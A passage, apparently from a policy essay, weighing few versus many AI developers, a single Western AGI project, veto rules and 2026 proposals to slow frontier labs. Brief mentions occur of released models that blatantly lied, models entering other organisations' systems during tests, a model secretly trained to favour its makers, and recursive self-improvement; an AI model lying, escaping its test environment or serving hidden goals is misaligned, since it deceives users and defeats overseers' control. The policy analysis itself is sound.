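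A rule of deferring to the group would also have silenced some people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember brave successes better than reckless failures, and that a vote might reasonably include outsiders. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. A central lab that cites the curse against open-weight rivals should expect to be suspected of that motive.

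### What a larger number of developers protects against

Konwinski objects to concentration on political as well as scientific grounds. He expects AI to change who holds power, as railways and electricity did, and writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". The concern is greatest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of intellectual work. *AGI and World Government*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, raises the possibility that if such an AI sped up its own improvement enough, its owner might become a de facto world government.

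Several competing labs would make that less likely, but the number of companies can be misleading, because the central labs depend on the same few cloud providers. Labs can also collude, or one can pull far ahead of the rest. Spreading power more widely is also risky, because criminals or hostile states may gain some of it. Reducing the political power of three developers would not justify giving a hundred the ability to make a biological weapon.

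A second argument is that a single developer is a single point of failure. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay for the Foresight Institute, warns that a central project would attract thieves and blackmailers, and that one bad accident there could be catastrophic. The institute funds decentralised AI projects, so it has a stake in the argument. The June shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a mild example, since one government order cut off every customer's access to both models.

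Extra developers reduce the risk from some kinds of failure and increase it from others, and much of the dispute depends on which kind people have in mind. Suppose each developer has an independent 10% chance of a serious failure. With five developers, the chance that all of them fail is 0.001%. This is the only figure that matters for outages, because customers can switch to another supplier. The chance that at least one fails is 41%, which is the figure that matters if the failure is releasing a model that helps someone start a pandemic, because one such release is enough.

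Diversity also protects against shared blind spots, because when everyone uses the same model, one security flaw or political bias affects everyone. This protection comes from groups that pre-train separately, with different data and methods, and there are far fewer of those than AI startups. In the example above, five companies whose products use the same base model have a 10% chance of failing together, because they have only one supplier. Many developers also train on similar internet text and on each other's outputs, so their models may share unnoticed weaknesses.

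The Foresight Institute essay also observes that the public often finds problems that a lab's own testers missed. This is a good reason to let many people examine a model, but they do not all have to train one. METR, for example, found weaknesses in Anthropic's risk reports without building a rival system.

### Howard's case against restricting models

Howard (2023) makes one of the most forceful arguments for wide access in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was responding to a proposal for safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. He noted that many of the proposal's authors had connections to OpenAI, Google or organisations funded by those companies' investors.

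He argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for harm, so the only way to guarantee safety is to deny people access to the model itself and offer them a restricted service. People inside the company still have the full model, which they can study, fine-tune and use to build the next one. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the gap in power between them and the public will be enormous, and ambitious or ruthless people will try to close it by training their own models, stealing weights or gaining control of the companies and regulators. He concludes that restrictions would keep powerful AI from the public but not from the people society most needs to fear.

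Howard prefers to regulate harmful uses, require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive systems, and protect the things an attacker would need. If a desktop DNA printer could make a dangerous virus, he would secure the printers, which would be a big job but a smaller one than controlling all the world's computers. He trusts that most people with full access to AI would use it to create and to protect.

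The second step has held up well, because a developer with the weights can do many things that an API customer cannot. But the conclusion follows only if imperfect control is no better than none. Stealing a central lab's weights takes skill and money that downloading published weights does not. A restriction that stops most criminals is useful even if it fails against a few governments.

Howard also argues that developing a model cannot itself be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This argument became less convincing in 2026, when central labs' models entered other organisations' systems during tests. The labs were using the models, but only to evaluate them, so rules on finished applications might have applied too late. Howard's trust in the well-meaning majority is more justified in fields where defenders can keep up with attackers, which may not include biology.

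Some of his forecasts also look less plausible now. He expected limits on computing power to be unenforceable because gamers could train large models together over the internet. Such projects exist, but their training runs are still tiny compared with the central labs'. He also argued against hurrying by citing an estimate that transformative AGI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Few people who follow AI closely would rely on that estimate now.

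### Should there be one Western project?

The extreme case of few developers is a single project run or overseen by the US government. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how having only one Western organisation do pre-training would affect racing, concentration of power and security.

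A single project would probably reduce racing between Western companies. The reduction might be small, because regulation could slow several companies too, and competitors have some reason to publish safety research and expose each other's failings. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling America's chips could lengthen its lead and let it slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might pool its own resources, or try to delay the project by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop.

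Forethought is most confident that a single project would concentrate power. The project would control more resources than any one company and work more closely with the government. It would have no competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, such as a model secretly trained to favour its makers. It would also have less reason to sell its best models widely. The government could require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but officials could later reverse that policy, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

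Combining AI development into one project could make it more or less secure. One project would have fewer systems to protect and could get help from intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if the government greatly expanded it, there would be more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought suspects that centralisation would do more to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to steal from a single project and would have an even stronger motive to try.

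Forethought's best guess is that having only one project would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but it is very uncertain. It thinks how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. It also rejects the claim that centralisation is inevitable. High training costs favour fewer developers, but if AGI earned more than twice its training cost, there would be room for at least two.

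Commenting on an online forum, one reader objected to *Should there be just one western AGI project?* by comparing each project to a draw from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous AIs. If a dangerous AI does more harm than a safe one can prevent, the reader argued, the world should have as few projects as possible, even if nobody is racing. One of the essay's writers replied that a single responsible lab could also save the rest, for example by finding a reliable way to control AI and sharing it, or by proving that common training methods are dangerous. He expected this effect to dominate for the next few years, but thought it could reverse once AI can design weapons that threaten the whole world.

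The same commenter argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. If attackers have a 50% chance of breaching a single project, and a 33% chance of breaching each of three because they must divide their efforts, they have a 70% chance of breaching at least one. The writers answered that security only has to be good enough for the danger. They thought the government could protect two to five projects against most attacks by foreign states. That seems possible but demanding. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), no AI company had by then reached the level of security that would stop criminal gangs.

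Another objection is that a central project might reach a given capability sooner, so its security in 2027, say, should be compared with that of several companies when they reach the same capability, perhaps in 2028. The single project looks safer on that comparison, though there is less time to prepare. The writers replied that the decision to centralise would signal to China that AGI was worth stealing. Another reader thought bureaucracy would slow AI progress, and saw this as a major advantage because it would leave more time for safety research. Readers disagreed about the evidence for such a slowdown, which was mostly the slow progress of government-funded fusion power.

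The writer who had defended competition was more worried about races in a later exchange, after companies had released models that blatantly lied and customers had used them anyway. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. This is a guess, but it is more useful than a general preference for few or many developers.

Forethought's conclusion depends heavily on its view that misaligned AI has a less than 10% chance of causing disaster. Someone who thinks disaster is much more likely could accept the rest of the analysis and still favour a single project. Strong Chinese open-weight models have also changed the comparison since 2024. Because these models are only months behind the leaders, a single Western project would not hold a monopoly for long or keep dangerous abilities in one place. The main benefit and the main drawback of centralising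 are therefore both probably smaller than they seemed.

### Designs for a central project

If a government did centralise AGI development, it could still divide authority within the project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether that should happen and proposes seven features in case it does:

- rapid reporting of dangerous capabilities, with a protected channel for dissent
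- agreed risk levels at which work must stop, and a way for technical staff to stop it in an emergency
- a board of technical experts with legal power to reject a new training run
- internal auditors, and a team that measures risk but does not manage it
- a division that tracks foreign projects and prepares for crises
- research on how to verify an international agreement to limit AI
- limits on how far AI may automate the project's own research

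The board matters most for the division of power, because Congress would give it authority that the project's managers could not take back on their own. Hastings-Woodhouse also borrows from existing institutions, such as an American system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Fast reports are useful only if the recipient is willing to act. Forethought asks what would stop a project with enormous power from ignoring all such checks, a question that organisational design alone cannot fully resolve.

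Belfield proposes that countries share control through a joint project between the United States, its democratic allies and the main AI and chip companies. He compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, which also shared costs between allies and became known for delays and overspending. He would support the project with domestic regulation, an international inspection agency and limits on chip exports to countries that refuse inspection.

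He ranks private companies, a national project and the allied project on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, avoiding conflict and preventing misuse by its owners. The national project comes first on security, and private companies come first only on feasibility, since they already exist. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and counting first places would be a mistake because the allied project protects nobody if governments never manage to build it. His assumption that only very large organizations can afford the largest training runs is still sound, but he acknowledges that better algorithms or training over the internet would weaken the plan.

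### Who can say no

Belfield's project would have one trainer, but several organisations would have a veto. Its chips could require a cryptographic signature from every partner before a large training run began. By contrast, a single developer can decide to release a model's weights openly.

Bostrom and colleagues show that letting any member of a group veto an action also causes errors, because the most pessimistic member decides and good projects are blocked too often. The table compares three rules for five independent decision-makers who each judge a release correctly 75% of the time.

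| Rule for release | Harmful model gets out | Beneficial model stays locked up |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release it | 76% | 0.1% |
| A majority must agree | 10% | 10% |
| All five must agree | 0.1% | 76% |

A majority vote produces the fewest mistakes overall, but the best rule depends on which mistake is worse. Requiring unanimous approval would be unreasonable for a model that writes advertisements, but it may make sense for one that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a long delay may be better than a release that nobody can reverse.

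Any such vote also requires deciding who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider limiting it to those able to take the action, which in AI would mean the central labs and a few second-tier labs. They object that this would exclude people who could have built the technology but chose not to because they thought it was dangerous, which would bias the vote towards going ahead. They also object that it would exclude everyone else affected by the result, including the thousands of smaller developers whose products depend on what the largest labs release.

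## Proposals to slow the leading labs, and their effect on the rest

During 2026, lab employees, chief executives and politicians proposed ways to slow the companies that train the strongest models. Most of these people worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI, so each new model helps produce the next one sooner. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly for this reason.

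These plans would affect which models a startup can get to adapt, and when, though none of them is aimed at such startups. A second-tier lab could either catch up with the leaders or fall under the same rules.

### The main proposals

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called in July for a US-led standards body that would vet the most advanced models before release and slow the industry if needed, as Constantin reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). The model for this body, FINRA, is a private, member-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. Amodei supports the idea. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the three companies were still planning the body in mid-September. They would be designing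 their own regulator, and could set standards that only a central lab can afford to meet, which would affect a second-tier lab as soon as it had to join.

Two weeks after Hassabis's proposal, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Staff of smaller labs such as Thinking Machines signed too, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

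Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the signatories turned to the government because a lab that slows down alone falls behind the others. Their letter has no legal force. The closest thing to the international effort they requested is the hotline the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step alone by admitting the METR team. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second step are legally difficult and would need government support. At the end of November, he followed the essay with an outline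 for legislation.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented on 23 September would go much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would also pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over both chambers in January, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

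The British plan is the least specific. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these is a limit on the speed of AI development, although Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

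| Proposal | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who decides | What smaller developers may still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Developers of the most advanced models | A new model nearing release | The body, once it exists | Probably release weaker models without review |
| Employee letter | Nobody yet | Left open | The US government and other countries | Everything they do now |
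| Amodei's outline for a law | Companies at or near the frontier | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | A government agency, helped by licensed testers | Train, adapt and publish models well behind the leaders |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Developers of the most advanced systems; everyone, in the case of superintelligence | Passage of the bill, then each deployment | The new department | Probably continue with less advanced systems |
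| Manchester Compact | Countries that sign it | Left open | G20 governments | Whatever their own governments allow |

### What Amodei would put into law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them:

- Companies assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release.
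- A government agency, or private testers that it licenses, examines every frontier model.
- Outside evaluators work inside each lab with access similar to an employee's.
- A lab waits before it uses a significantly stronger model to improve the next one.
- Once a model reaches certain capability thresholds, the government blocks its training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

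These demands are much stronger than his earlier ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI models to aeroplanes and called for compulsory tests for models above a compute threshold and for government power to block their deployment. The new plan would also let an agency stop a training run. In September, he considered limiting the compute that labs use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a lab for making its models safer, according to Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026).

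The proposed wait would last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day version, during which its staff may use a new model for safety and security work but not for research into more capable models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure on labs to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors. The company has also postponed pre-training of its next model from November until at least January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

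OpenAI published its own essay on the same day. In it, OpenAI proposes shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which would rise only as safeguards are shown to work, and discloses that it paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh points out that the essay gives the government no role and includes no waiting period or means of enforcement. Smaller developers would therefore have nothing to comply with and no assurance that the leading labs were keeping to the limits.

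### How a halt would change the gap

According to Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, open-weight models trailed the central labs' models by eight points on its index, or about four months, which suggests both sides gain about two points a month. If the central labs halted development for 90 days while everyone else continued at that pace, they would gain roughly six points on the central labs, and the gap would shrink to about two.

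For other assumptions, let L and F stand for the points that leaders and followers gain in each of the three months:

gap afterwards = 8 − 3 × (F − L)

| What happens during the 90 days | L | F | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders stop; followers continue as before | 0 | 2 | 2 points |
| Leaders stop; followers lose half their pace without new releases to learn from | 0 | 1 | 5 points |
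| Leaders stop; followers cannot advance without them | 0 | 0 | 8 points |
| Leaders continue, but without a new model that would have made them 20% faster | 1.67 | 2 | 7 points |
| Leaders continue, but without any help from AI | 1 | 2 | 5 points |

The second and third rows account for followers copying published ideas and training on the answers of stronger models. In a short halt, followers would probably lose less than these rows assume, because those who are four months behind still have four months of existing releases to learn from, which is longer than the halt. A year-long halt would slow them much more.

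The last two rows are closer to Amodei's waiting period, which restricts how a lab uses a new model in research. The lab could still test the model, sell it and continue its research with the previous one. The 20% is only an illustration. The final row is an upper limit, based on METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A lab that lost all of that help would progress at about half speed, but under Amodei's plan it would lose only the newest model's help.

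The starting figures are also uncertain. Under Epoch AI's stricter test, the lag was six months. With that lag, each side gains only 1.3 points a month, and a complete halt leaves a gap of four points instead of two.

The wait recurs with each new model, so its effect adds up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulates this with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the simulation, 60-day waits delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and 14-day waits delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because a lab's best existing model is only slightly worse than its new one.

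A delay of 126 days is about as long as the best open-weight models' current lag behind the leaders. If it applied only to the leaders, the followers could in principle catch up, though they would have less compute for automated research and fewer new releases to learn from. The makers of large open-weight models, most of them Chinese, would benefit most, along with startups that build on those models. Startups that rent a closed model would gain nothing from a narrower gap, and would wait longer for an upgrade if the lab also paused its releases.

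### Whether only the largest labs need restraint

The argument for exempting smaller developers is mainly about compute. An AI system that does research still needs chips to test its ideas. A group with a thousandth of OpenAI's research chips could download an equally good system but run only a thousandth as many experiments of the same size. Self-improvement should therefore take off first in a few companies, where evaluators can watch for it, and thousands of smaller developers can be exempted.

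Amodei wrote in his August post on X that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would adjust the speed of the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up".

The argument is persuasive about who could start a runaway process, but weaker about other dangers. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether it is the first with that ability or the tenth. A rule that covers only the leading labs gives society some months to prepare, but it does not settle what happens when the next group of developers reaches the same capabilities.

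How a law to slow the leading labs affects smaller developers depends on how it defines the frontier. Suppose a central lab's model reaches a dangerous level of capability in January and an open-weight developer's model reaches it in May. If the law covers only the best models of the day, the open-weight developer may release its model freely, because the leading labs have better ones by May. If the law sets a fixed level of capability, the open-weight developer has to meet the same safety standard as the central lab. It would struggle to do so, since users can train an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests.

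Amodei's August post suggests the first kind of law, while the capability thresholds in his November plan suggest the second. The plan is limited to companies "at or near" the frontier, but this does not settle the matter, because it is unclear whether a lab that stays four months behind counts as near. A sensible combination would apply the waiting period only to labs with enough compute for large-scale automated research, and the safety thresholds to any model that reaches them. Smaller developers would then be exempt from the waiting period while they stayed small, but would know in advance that the safety thresholds might one day apply to them.

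### Objections and replies

Some critics think pacing would protect the companies that are already ahead. Parekh describes compulsory tests combined with capability thresholds as close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. Established labs have the staff and government contacts to obtain such a licence, while a newcomer near the threshold might wait months for one. Amodei replies that a slower leader is easier to catch. This is correct for developers below the threshold, but it helps those who reach the threshold only if the agency works quickly and applies the same standard to everyone.

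Investors did not treat Anthropic's own delay as a serious loss. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. But they had fallen below their initial price the week before, so one morning's trading is weak evidence of what pacing would cost.

A second objection is that a slowdown would let China take the lead. Amodei himself estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A complete 90-day halt would use up between a quarter and half of that lead. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft quickly supported the September plan, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Nvidia would lose sales if labs bought fewer chips.

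Amodei replies that export controls can slow China while American labs take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and supports the three export-control bills that Amodei recommends. Amodei's argument is stronger for a waiting period than for a halt, because a waiting period sets the leaders back only a little.

Others object that the plans are far too weak. Häggström, a critic of the race to superintelligence, had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the 50 to 85. Gould and Bostock raise the same objection based on a simulation. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but in the simulation even the 60-day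 wait provides only about four months.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, longer than America's lead over China allows. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

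Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He presents the 14-day wait as a small first step that Anthropic may lengthen, and says even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

Lifland's plan would affect smaller developers more than Amodei's would. An agreement that slowed both countries would have to cover the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. Developers elsewhere could keep the weights they already had, but the free upgrades that have kept them within months of the leaders would come more slowly or stop.
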